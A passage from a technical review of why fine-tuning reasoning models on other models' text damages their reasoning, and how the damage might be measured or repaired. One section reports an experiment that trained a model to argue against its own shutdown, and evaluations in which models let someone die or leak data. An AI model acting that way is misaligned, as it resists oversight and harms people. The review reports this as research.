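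But LoRA can damage that Llama model too. Twist and colleagues, who called it Llama-R1-8B, found that it lost 16 points on GSM8K after LoRA training on chemistry answers without traces. Training the same model on refusals, with much the same method, did little damage. Unlike the chemistry answers, the refusal examples contained a short trace, so they never taught the model to leave the trace empty. LoRA's success in the refusal experiment therefore seems to depend on the data at least as much as on the method. Training Qwen3-8B on both datasets, with both methods and several ranks, would show how much the data and the method each contribute.

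### Protecting chosen directions

Standard LoRA limits how many directions an update can change but not which ones. Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, add a restriction on the direction. They find the k strongest singular directions of each original weight matrix and project them out of the update:

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)BA(I − VVᵀ),

where U and V hold the k strongest output and input directions. They prove that this leaves all k pieces of the original matrix exactly as they were. They report less forgetting with k set to 16 or 128, but only for LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are not reasoning models.

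OPLoRA assumes that a matrix's strongest directions hold the knowledge most worth keeping. Intruder dimensions give reason to doubt this, because they cause forgetting even though they are nearly perpendicular to every original direction. Reasoning learned late in training could also depend on weaker directions, which OPLoRA does not protect.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried a similar projection on a reasoning model, applying it to the finished LoRA update of their 14B model. With k at 64, the best version beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, and did slightly better on one set of programming problems and slightly worse on another. The projection also weakened refusals, so they had to scale the update up again to restore safety. Ordinary LoRA updates already overlapped a little less with the original weights than full fine-tuning updates did, which may be why removing the remaining overlap helped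 so little.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, choose what to protect by measuring how sensitive the old abilities are to each adapter weight. Their method, LaLoRA, uses a Laplace approximation, which treats the old loss as a bowl around the starting point and estimates how steep it is in each direction. In its simplest form it adds a penalty to the training loss,

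(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²,

where wᵢ is an adapter weight, wᵢ⁰ is its starting value and Fᵢ is the estimated steepness. A larger λ protects more of the old abilities and slows learning of the new task. A small sample of text that stands in for the original training data is enough to estimate F.

Sliwa and colleagues tested this by teaching a Llama model mathematics while protecting its general knowledge, so they didn't test whether it protects mathematical reasoning a model already has. For a reasoning model, a developer could estimate F from the model's own traces on hard problems. The penalty would then protect the directions those traces depend on, whether or not they are the strongest in the weight matrices.

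## Whether the length and effort of training traces matter

Text from another model usually differs from the student's own in length as well as style. Some of the damage attributed to the unfamiliar source might therefore come from traces that are too short or too long, or that reflect less reasoning effort than the student normally uses. Researchers can test this by varying length and effort while using the same model to write all the traces.

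### Short and long traces from the same model

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* comes close to doing so. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's traces, write two sets of 800 correct solutions to mathematics problems. For the first set, the model was given only the problem, and its responses averaged about 12,000 tokens. For the second, it was also given a correct solution, and its responses averaged about 2,000 tokens. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

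| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Its own long solutions | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Its own short solutions | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

Both sets had the same author and number of examples, and every answer was correct, so none of these factors explains the gap. The amount of training did differ, because the long set contained about six times as many tokens, but the copy trained on it lost less.

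The short solutions also contained far fewer expressions of doubt. In a related test on 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per response when it worked alone (14 per 1,000 tokens) and 9 times when it had a solution to follow (5 per 1,000 tokens). The short solutions were also off-policy, because the model wrote them with a solution in its prompt but trained on them without one. A model that has read the solution can go straight to the answer, so its response is a poor example of how to solve the problem unaided.

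*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an attempt to isolate the effect of expressing doubt. The researchers told several models to reason without expressing doubt, then trained each on 800 of its own correct solutions written that way. On AIME 2024, the same 7B model fell from 50% to 30%, and a 32B model from the same family fell from 80% to 43%. The test has only 30 problems, so those are losses of 6 and 11 problems. Solutions without doubt are presumably shorter, so length could still be part of the cause.

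Another of their experiments separates length from effort better, though it involves no training. They cut off failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models at various points and let the models continue, sometimes after inserting a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The models recovered more often with the phrase. The difference was largest when the models had already written 90% of the failed solution, where continuing without it almost never worked. The phrase itself adds almost no length, although it may lead a model to write more afterwards.

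### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation, the method used in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, brings the same imbalance into training. The student writes the text and training moves its token probabilities towards a teacher's, as in the on-policy phase of Qwen3's distillation. But this teacher is a copy of the student that has also read a worked solution, so the target comes from a model with information the student will not have when tested.

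Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried this on five reasoning models with 15,000 mathematics problems. They capped the student's responses at 4,096 tokens during training and 38,912 during testing. They tested the models on problems from school competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with 16 attempts at each problem. They trained each model with three random seeds, and all 15 trained copies scored below their originals. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each lost nearly six points. Olmo-3-7B-Think lost 0.8 points, which could be chance.

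The drop in performance depended on how long the models could reason. The trained models did as well as the originals or better with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but only matched them or did worse with 32,000 or more.

The 4,096-token cap on training responses could explain the damage, since a student trained only on responses within that limit might lose the ability to produce longer ones. To test this, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B under the same cap with different teachers.

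| Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, shown the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student, shown the solution | 30.8 |

The gain from the ordinary Qwen3-8B teacher is small enough to be due to chance, but the 4.2-point gap between the two Qwen3-8B teachers is too large for that, and the cap alone can't be the cause.

The harm also doesn't seem to come simply from the teacher knowing the answer. When the teacher saw only the final answer, the students' accuracy and response length stayed much closer to their original levels. When Kaur and colleagues told a teacher for Qwen3-8B to be concise, without showing it any answer, the student's responses became shorter and its accuracy at long budgets fell below the original model's. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) found that, where self-distillation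 helps, a worked solution to an unrelated problem can replace the real one. If the same is true where self-distillation harms, the damage comes from how a teacher behaves after reading a worked solution. Repeating Kaur and colleagues' experiment with unrelated solutions would test this.

### Fewer places to change course

Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher that sees a full solution trains the student not to explore. They call a position in a trace a fork if the teacher gives the most likely next token a probability below 0.25, which leaves several continuations open. In traces by Qwen3-4B, the median share of forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher saw the solution. For a similar model without a reasoning trace, the share stayed at about 6%.

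A teacher that has seen the solution also penalises the student for reconsidering. In one trace that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait", and this teacher gave "wait" about 1/144 of the probability the student did. It also penalised similar words in a trace that reached the right answer. A teacher without the solution tended to favour them.

This is a plausible mechanism, but the fork rates describe the teacher, not the trained student. The students' responses shrank by 21%, from 19,395 tokens to 15,391, and the number of backtracking words per response fell by 19%, so most of that drop comes from the shorter responses. But checking words such as "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens.

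With a Qwen3-8B teacher that had seen the solutions, the student solved 61 of the 90 problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 62 with the ordinary teacher, and it gave a wider variety of answers. The number solved barely fell, although a narrower search should also put some problems out of reach. Perhaps the student commits sooner to its first idea in each attempt, so separate attempts reach different answers. Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that fork suppression is the cause.

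*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* reports the most direct test, in which reinforcement learning penalised ten words that express doubt, even in correct solutions. Accuracy fell, but less than under self-distillation. Responses also became shorter, so even this test changed doubt and length together.

The same paper helps explain why a developer might miss the damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics questions. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised the training score and cut responses to as little as an eighth of their length. But the fewer the questions, the more accuracy fell on problems outside the training set. A model can stop checking its work on a few familiar kinds of question without losing accuracy on them, but then make mistakes on other problems that require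 checking.

### Long traces and small students

Concern about overly long traces began with small models. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on long or short solutions to the same 7,500 problems. Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and those of 7 billion or more did better with long ones. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 34.2% after training on short solutions and 27.0% after training on long ones, while Qwen2.5-32B averaged 59.3% and 73.0%, respectively. A 3B student did better with a mix of one long solution to four short ones than with either kind alone. But one model wrote the long solutions and another wrote the short ones, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of which model wrote them.

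In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained student models on varying numbers of traces, all from DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 traces, Gemma3-1B kept about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%. After 16,000, the 14B model was well above its starting accuracy, but Qwen2.5-0.5B was still below its own after 220,000. Since more traces of the same kind reversed the damage in the 14B model, neither their source nor their length can have been harmful in itself.

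Luo and colleagues argue that student models copy the style of long reasoning before they learn to use it. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen responses containing reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. On invented arithmetic problems, which need no mathematical insight, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy fell by 30%. The model repeated "wait" and restated equations, and its mistakes accumulated.

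### Stopping at the bottom of a dip

Luo and colleagues changed the amount of data and the amount of training together. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained student models for eight passes over a fixed set of 20,480 mathematics problems with traces by Qwen3-32B, and tested them throughout. Scores on programming, science and instruction following often fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting level. Responses grew longer and then shorter, and scores tended to be lowest when responses were longest.

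Both repetition and the number of training steps mattered. After 640 steps of 32 examples each, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 when trained with eight passes through about 2,500 problems, and 48.0% when trained with one pass through all 20,480. But with 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate, scores fell broadly and responses grew longer again.

A developer who trains briefly to limit the damage could therefore stop at the worst moment. A further comparison suggests that this warning applies only if the data can teach the student to reason. All the rows below use the same mathematics problems.

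| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-32B's traces and answers | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same answers without the traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

Short answers from Qwen3-32B did no harm here, but human-written ones nearly halved the programming score, and students trained on the human-written answers showed little or no recovery. The quality or authorship of the answers mattered more than their brevity. However, these students were base models that had not been trained to reason at length. AWS's Nova model had been, and it collapsed when trained without traces.

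Fine-tuning data that teaches refusals is unlikely to contain anything that would restore a student model's math ability, so there is little reason to expect more of it to help. In Huang and colleagues' work, the performance of Qwen3-8B, a true reasoning model, fell and then recovered, but the model was training on code traces it had helped generate. Nobody has shown the same recovery with short, unrelated data.

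### Cutting out the middle

Student models may not need whole traces. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed about a fifth of the tokens from the middle of a set of stored traces. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 67.5% on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and mathematics problems after training on the shortened traces, and 65.8% after training on the full ones. Keeping only the beginnings gave 62.2%, and keeping only the ends gave 59.9%. The 1.7-point gain is too small to show that cutting the middle helps, but the cut evidently did little harm.

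How the traces were shortened made a much larger difference. On a set of 1,000 problems, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 73.5% with full traces, 75.2% with the middle removed, 70.9% with randomly chosen steps, and 60.1% when Claude Sonnet 4 had compressed them. Compression changed the traces' author and style as well as their length, so the last result can't be attributed to brevity. Hwang and colleagues suggest that middle sections mostly contain redundant checks and detours. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that doubt is useful, unless the beginnings and ends contain enough doubt for a student model to learn it.

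Most of these students were base or ordinary chat models. For the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B, the team left the traces whole but ignored the middle fifth of each when computing the training signal. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 51.2% to 52.4% with reinforcement learning and from 61.2% to 63.4% with on-policy distillation.

### Training at one effort and testing at another

Effort and length are different properties of a trace. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the effort setting barely changed trace length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on most other tasks. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the model Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. Higher effort led models to approach tasks differently, so low-effort traces are not just shortened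 high-effort traces.

There is little controlled evidence on training at the wrong effort level, and no published experiment appears to have fine-tuned gpt-oss on text from one level and tested it at another. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model trained on gpt-oss-120b's responses at three effort levels, each with its own tag, and its accuracy rose with effort. But the model was trained on all three levels together, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on only one would perform.

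Models that can switch reasoning on and off provide rough evidence on this question. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by self-distillation with reasoning off, then tested it with reasoning on. It scored 59.0%, compared with 59.1% before training and 53.2% when trained with reasoning on. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), a model trained on a mix of examples with and without reasoning did almost as well in reasoning mode as one trained only on examples with reasoning. With reasoning off, the mixed model wrote much longer answers than a model trained only on direct answers, so training for one mode can affect the other. In both experiments, however, training on direct answers did little harm to reasoning when the prompt marked them as direct answers.

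Low-effort training text might be riskier when it isn't labelled as low-effort. *e1* (2025) reports that a model had to learn to respond to an effort setting, and that after it learned this on mathematics, the setting also controlled the length and accuracy of its outputs in other subjects. If effort generalises this easily, fine-tuning on narrow, low-effort data could lower the model's effort in all subjects.

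### Isolating length and effort

To isolate the effect of length, researchers could have a reasoning model solve each problem 32 times without hints, then train one copy of it on the shortest correct solutions and another on the longest. Both copies would then learn from correct solutions to the same problems, written by the same model. The researchers would pair short and long solutions that express doubt at similar rates and have similar average loss per token. They would run the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of examples and once with equal numbers of tokens. The tests would need a token limit high enough that neither copy's answers were cut off. Repeating the experiment with another model's solutions would show whether length matters more than which model wrote them.

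To test whether effort matters, researchers could have gpt-oss write its own training data at low and high reasoning effort. They would then train four copies of the model, pairing each kind of text with each instruction ("Reasoning: low" or "Reasoning: high"), and test all four at both settings. If low-effort text is harmful in itself, both copies trained on it should get worse at high effort. If the harm comes from a mismatch between the text and the instruction, the copy trained on low-effort text under "Reasoning: high" should decline most.

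Either experiment could still leave it unclear whether a student reasons worse or just reasons less. For models with two modes, *Thinking Leakage* (2026) proposes distinguishing these by steering how strongly a model engages its reasoning while keeping its weights fixed. To test a damaged student this way, researchers would raise its engagement to the original model's level and measure how much accuracy returns.

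## Whether the ability is lost or only suppressed

A student model that does badly at mathematics after fine-tuning may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it. A little training can restore a suppressed ability, but the model has to relearn a lost one, which takes a lot of compute for a reasoning model. *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines' account of its training experiments, cites a figure of 17,920 GPU hours for the reinforcement learning behind one small Qwen3 model.

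The four explanations lead to different expectations about how a damaged model should respond to three cheap remedies.

| Explanation | A little training on its own unrelated answers | Starting the response for it | Many attempts at each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped reasoning | Quick recovery if the answers include traces | Opening the trace should be enough | Helps if the model still reasons sometimes |
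| Unfamiliar reasoning | Quick recovery | Its own words should help more than another model's | Helps when an attempt falls back into old habits |
| Distance from the original | Recovery as its outputs return to the original's | Helps if later tokens move closer to the original's | No clear prediction |
| Shared weights | Slow recovery | Little help | Little help on problems that need the lost skill |

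The last row holds only if fine-tuning has erased the old skill. New weights can also interfere with a skill without erasing it. Shuttleworth and colleagues, for example, removed a third of the forgetting by weakening a few directions in the weights. Quick recovery is therefore evidence against erasure, but not against every version of the shared-weights explanation.

### Retraining on the student's old chat answers

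Prasanna and colleagues damaged several students by training them on Llama-8B's chat answers. Training each student on everyday chat answers it had written before the damage usually restored its original performance quickly, although those answers were unrelated to the test problems. The team considers this its best evidence for the unfamiliar-reasoning explanation, because a small set of chat answers can't teach olympiad mathematics from scratch. Xu, Prasanna and Westover (2026) later found in *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* that the benefit for Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked after about 320 of the model's own answers.

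De la Fuente and Conmy saw a similar recovery in Qwen3-32B, which does write a reasoning trace. Training on Claude Opus's text had cut its GPQA Diamond score from about 70% to about 48%. Further training on its own answers to generic prompts brought a model trained this way back to 71.2%, but also removed much of the behaviour it had learned from Opus. When the researchers instead mixed generic answers into the Opus training from the start, the model scored 71.7% with its own answers and 38.9% with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts, in one run of each.

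These results show that the repair takes little training. They are weaker evidence that the ability was there all along, because the original model wrote the repair data. Its weights are close to the damaged student's, so training on its answers could pull the student's weights back towards their old values, whatever the answers are about. The retraining might then be efficiently restoring an ability that had been lost.

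Another worry is that LoRA can only cause shallow damage, since it leaves the original weights frozen. Prasanna and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning on their students with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The Qwen students recovered completely, but Llama-70B recovered only in part. It was also the model that got worse in both modes of the two-mode experiment. This is the team's best candidate for a lasting loss, but the recovery training may have been too weak. The team suspects that Llama-70B's answers are hard to tell apart from Llama-8B's. If so, training on them would do little to move the student away from Llama-8B's habits.

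Thinking Machines recovered a different skill, instruction following, without losing what the model had just learned. Training Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then had the damaged model write responses to chat prompts and used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which raised the score to 83%. Its score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%. However, IFEval barely depends on reasoning, and the initial loss was small. Training on documents alone had lowered the score to 45%, and Thinking Machines reports no recovery from that point.

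### Starting the response in the student's own words

Prasanna and colleagues also tried to repair the damaged models without changing their weights. They used prefilling, which means writing the first part of a model's response and letting the model continue. They took Qwen models trained on Llama-8B's answers and prefilled their solutions with text that Qwen had written before that training. The openings improved the damaged Qwen models much faster than they improved Llama models. Any model might benefit from being given part of a solution, but this difference suggests that the openings also helped Qwen return to its old way of working.

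The Llama models are a weak control because they are worse at mathematics and so may have been less able to use a good opening. Lu and colleagues found that even undamaged models differ in how much they gain from the same opening. A better control would give the damaged Qwen model openings of the same length and quality written by a different strong model. Openings with Qwen's usual headings and formatting but no mathematics would be better still, since any improvement would have to come from the style.

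Prefilling can also fail when the ability is intact. Prefilling the tag that opens the trace was not enough for one of Sheikh's two models, but that model may have needed more than a tag to return to its usual reasoning.

### Sixty-four attempts at each problem

If a damaged model can still solve a problem occasionally, it should succeed given enough attempts. Prasanna and colleagues gave Qwen-30B up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, before and after training on Llama-8B's answers. The gap between the two versions narrowed with more attempts but didn't close.

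This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than it looks. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose fine-tuning lowers p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 0.30 to 0.05. The gap is 25 points with one attempt, but only 4 points with 64, when the chances are almost 100% and 96%. The gap would shrink in the same way between any strong model and a weaker one, whatever the cause of the weakness. The gap that remains is more informative, because it probably means that the damaged model now almost never solves some problems. A model with p = 0.001, for example, has only a 6% chance of solving a problem in 64 attempts.

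Prasanna and colleagues took the idea from research on reinforcement learning, which found that base models catch up with their trained versions when both have many attempts. By that standard, a base model already has most of the ability to reason, and reinforcement learning mainly makes it reliable. If a student lost everything it gained from reinforcement learning, its ability would therefore count as only suppressed, even though someone who asked it a question once would notice the difference.

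### Why reinforcement learning works only sometimes

Prasanna and colleagues also tried to restore damaged students with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. They trained on olympiad problems and tested on programming problems as well. The results were inconsistent, but they suspect better settings would recover more.

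Other researchers have found that whether reinforcement learning restores lost accuracy depends on how far the fine-tuning had gone. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on a card game and tested on a variant of it. After moderate fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised a Llama model's accuracy on the variant from 9.0% to 15.4% and a Qwen model's from 17.1% to 19.7%. After severe overfitting, it no longer restored the lost accuracy. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) likewise reports recovery only from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200.

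Reinforcement learning may fail to restore an ability that the model still has. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, because no attempt is better than the average. If a damaged model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 92% of cases. Reinforcement learning may also restore an ability that was lost, since training on olympiad problems can teach a model to solve them. An informative test would compare how quickly the damaged model recovers with how quickly a model that never had the ability learns it.

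### Responses that never reach an answer

De la Fuente and Conmy examined how responses go wrong in a damaged model, a version of Qwen3-32B that scored 50.5% on GPQA Diamond after full fine-tuning on Claude Opus's text. It gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with about 98% for the original model.

Raising the 20,000-token limit on responses would probably not have helped the models trained on Opus's text, although de la Fuente and Conmy didn't try it. They found where the model first committed to an answer in each response, then calculated what the accuracy would have been under shorter limits. The models trained on Opus's text answered quickly when they answered at all, and their accuracy levelled off well before 20,000 tokens, whereas the original model's accuracy was still rising as the limit approached 20,000.

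The damaged model and the original each got about 71% of the questions they answered right (50.5/71 and 70/98, respectively). But the damaged model tended to leave the harder questions unanswered, so its 71% comes from an easier set. The matching accuracy therefore doesn't show that the damaged model reasons as well as before and only fails to finish.

An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a test has 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones.

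| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Total right | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answers everything | 58 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 70 | 70% |
| Damaged, answers only the easy ones | 50 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 50 | 71% |

On the 70 questions that both models answered, the damaged model got 50 right and the original got 58, although the damaged model looks slightly more accurate when each is scored on all the questions it answered. Of the 20 correct answers the damaged model lost, 12 were on questions it didn't finish and 8 were on questions it got wrong.

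De la Fuente and Conmy made this matched comparison with the real responses. The damaged models were less accurate than the original even on the questions they answered, so failing to finish explains much of the loss but not all of it. Twist and colleagues treat steady accuracy among valid traces as a sign of collapse, but the same caution applies to that measure because it also leaves out the responses a model failed to complete.

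Neither kind of error has to be permanent. The version of Qwen3-32B that returned to 71.2% after training on its own answers must have largely overcome any errors of either kind.

### Comparing with a model that never had the ability

Research on forgetting in simpler settings offers better ways to tell a lost ability from a suppressed one. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about invented people and then trained it on a new task. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old facts fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained it briefly on half of the old facts and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all of these right, and still 96% when the retraining came at the end of training on the new task. The model couldn't have worked out one invented person's birthplace from another's, so it must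 have kept the facts it hadn't seen again.

This test doesn't work for mathematics, where practice on half of the problems can teach a model to solve the rest. Researchers need a control model that starts at the same level and never had the skill. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used such a control with small models that write children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists, trained them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for one of these models and for a control whose original training included no twists.

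| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had learned twists, then stopped | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Had never learned twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Both models started at 12%, but the one that had once written twists relearned them much faster. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. Nearly every percentage Jain and colleagues report is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on very few stories. Still, all six models that had once written twists were ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps.

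Whether a skill survives also depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, but they could still interpret those rules in input text and lost that ability only after far more training.

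Their explanation involves two processes. In suppression, the fine-tuning data push the weights steadily away from the unused rules, so the weights move a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. In erosion, random noise in the updates wears away the internal representations of those rules. Random steps partly cancel, so they move the weights only in proportion to η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore delay suppression by a factor of 10 and erosion by a factor of 100. Runs at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

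Luo, Lee and colleagues also measured how quickly one model relearned the missing rules. Before the erosion, it relearned three of the grammar's four levels faster than an untrained model learned them. After the erosion, it was faster on only one level and slower on the other three. But relearning had already begun to slow while the representations were intact, because longer fine-tuning had made the old rules less and less probable, so slow relearning alone doesn't prove that the ability was lost.

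A model trained on English and French behaved much the same way when the researchers fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it had stopped writing French, and the damage to its representations came later. But in two small Qwen coding models, the team found this separation only in some cases.

### Which damage is shallow

There is good evidence that the damage to Qwen models can be repaired with little training. The evidence covers chat models and a reasoning model, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and tests in mathematics and science. In each case, though, the damage came from one fairly short round of training, and in Prasanna and colleagues' recovery experiments, Llama-8B wrote all the text that caused it. Llama-70B's partial recovery is unexplained. Nobody has reported whether Olmo-3-7B recovers from its collapse on GSM8K, or whether a model recovers after training on hundreds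 of millions of tokens of another model's reasoning, the amount Huang and colleagues used.

It is less certain that the ability was intact before the repair, but this can be tested without repair data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught OLMo 2 1B new facts until it failed to recall many old ones. They then removed only the strongest single direction from the change that training had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts but somewhat reduced recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

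Palit and colleagues suggest that training first moves the model's internal states in whatever direction helps with all the new examples, which hides the old facts without erasing them. This shift lasted if the new facts had something useful in common; otherwise it later receded, and some of the old facts came back without any retraining. A teacher's style is common to every example and always helps predict the next token, so by this reasoning its effect should last throughout fine-tuning but be easy to remove. Researchers could test this by taking a Qwen student damaged by fine-tuning on Llama-8B's chat answers and removing the strongest direction from its weight updates. If its olympiad scores recovered, the rest of the updates could not have done much harm.

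Comparing the damaged student with an untrained control would be more informative. For a reasoning model, the control could be a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning that solves about as many problems as the damaged student. Researchers would train both on the same few hundred chat answers by the original model. If the control improved just as much, it must have learned the skill from the answers or acquired it through them from the original's weights. If only the damaged student improved, it must have kept something the control never had. Repeating this with students damaged by 300, 3,000 and 30,000 steps of fine-tuning would show how much of that fine-tuning it takes to remove the damaged student's advantage.

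## Whether a model can safely learn from its own outputs

A damaged Qwen student usually recovers after a little training on chat answers it wrote before the damage. Having the student write its own fine-tuning data might also prevent the damage. This often works better than using another model's text, but several teams have made models worse by training them on their own outputs.

### The same drafts, rewritten by two models

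In their experiments with rewritten drafts, de la Fuente and Conmy taught Qwen3.5-4B two behaviours, concern for animal welfare and a tendency to argue against its own shutdown. The welfare data consisted of answers to ordinary questions, such as whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it outdoors. Either GPT-4.1 or Qwen drafted each answer, and one of the two then rewrote it to spell out the reasons behind the behaviour.

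Fine-tuning the student on GPT-4.1's rewrites lowered its GPQA accuracy more than fine-tuning it on its own rewrites, regardless of who wrote the drafts. But training on its own rewrites still lowered its accuracy by about five points.

Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites also produced both behaviours more strongly, which may explain some of the extra damage. The gap was clear only on GPQA, not on MMLU or mathematics.

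The same trade-off appeared in Qwen3-32B, which de la Fuente and Conmy trained on a philosophical outlook meant to make it less self-interested. The model scored 60.6% on GPQA after training on its own text, compared with 48.0% after training on Claude Opus's text. In simulated scenarios that tempt a model to let someone die or leak data, the original model misbehaved 40–46% of the time, compared with 12% for the version trained on its own text and 2–3% for the version trained on Opus's text.

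### Splitting a trace between teacher and student

The student's own text can't supply skills that only the teacher has. Huang and colleagues designed a method called TESSY to get the teacher's skill without its style. The teacher writes the capability tokens in a reasoning trace, which carry the solution, such as code, formulas and deductions. The student writes the style tokens, which set the tone or link one step to the next, such as "Okay, let's see" or "but".

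The student writes the first 20 tokens, because traces tend to open with a stock phrase. A small classifier called a boundary predictor labels each token as style or capability, and TESSY deletes everything from the first capability token onwards. If the student wrote "Okay, let's see. We could sort the list and", TESSY would keep only "Okay, let's see." The teacher then writes the next 20 tokens, given the problem and the text so far, and a second predictor cuts those from the first style token onwards. After a cut, the other model takes over. If there is nothing to cut, the same model writes another 20 tokens. When the trace is finished, the student writes the final answer alone.

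To train the predictors, Huang and colleagues had the teacher mark the style phrases in 100,000 excerpts from each model's traces. Predictors trained on 500 excerpts worked nearly as well. The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens in the finished data.

The experiments used TESSY to improve Qwen3-8B's programming, with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, and compared TESSY with six other ways of answering the same questions. In two of these, the student, Qwen3-8B, wrote everything. In one, it wrote five responses to each question and the teacher picked the best. In the other, which the paper calls self-distillation, it read the teacher's answer before writing its own trace and answer. Training lasted up to nine passes through 80,000 examples.

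| Who wrote the training data | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 60.2 | 76.7 | 69.2 |
| Student, best of five | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 | 60.6 | 75.4 | 66.8 |
| Student, after reading the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 72.0 | 62.3 |
| Student's trace, teacher's answer | 35.3 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 60.4 | 74.8 | 64.5 |
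| Teacher's trace, student's answer | 47.9 | 24.4 | 12.5 | 54.3 | 77.8 | 69.1 |
| Half the examples each | 45.5 | 22.0 | 11.9 | 57.4 | 75.2 | 61.6 |
| Teacher | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 55.8 | 76.9 | 66.5 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 59.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 |

TESSY was the only method that clearly improved Qwen3-8B's programming. Training on the teacher's own text also did most of its damage in programming. It left AIME 2024 scores almost unchanged and lowered AIME 2025 scores by less than one problem out of 30. In contrast, Prasanna and colleagues found that training on chat data damaged mathematics. Perhaps Qwen3-8B learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b only on programming problems, much as the two-mode students did worse only under the teacher's tag.

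### What TESSY changes besides style

Huang and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in style caused most of the harm. But TESSY's responses were also, on average, 7,594 tokens shorter than those gpt-oss-120b generated alone, and shorter than Qwen3-8B's own.

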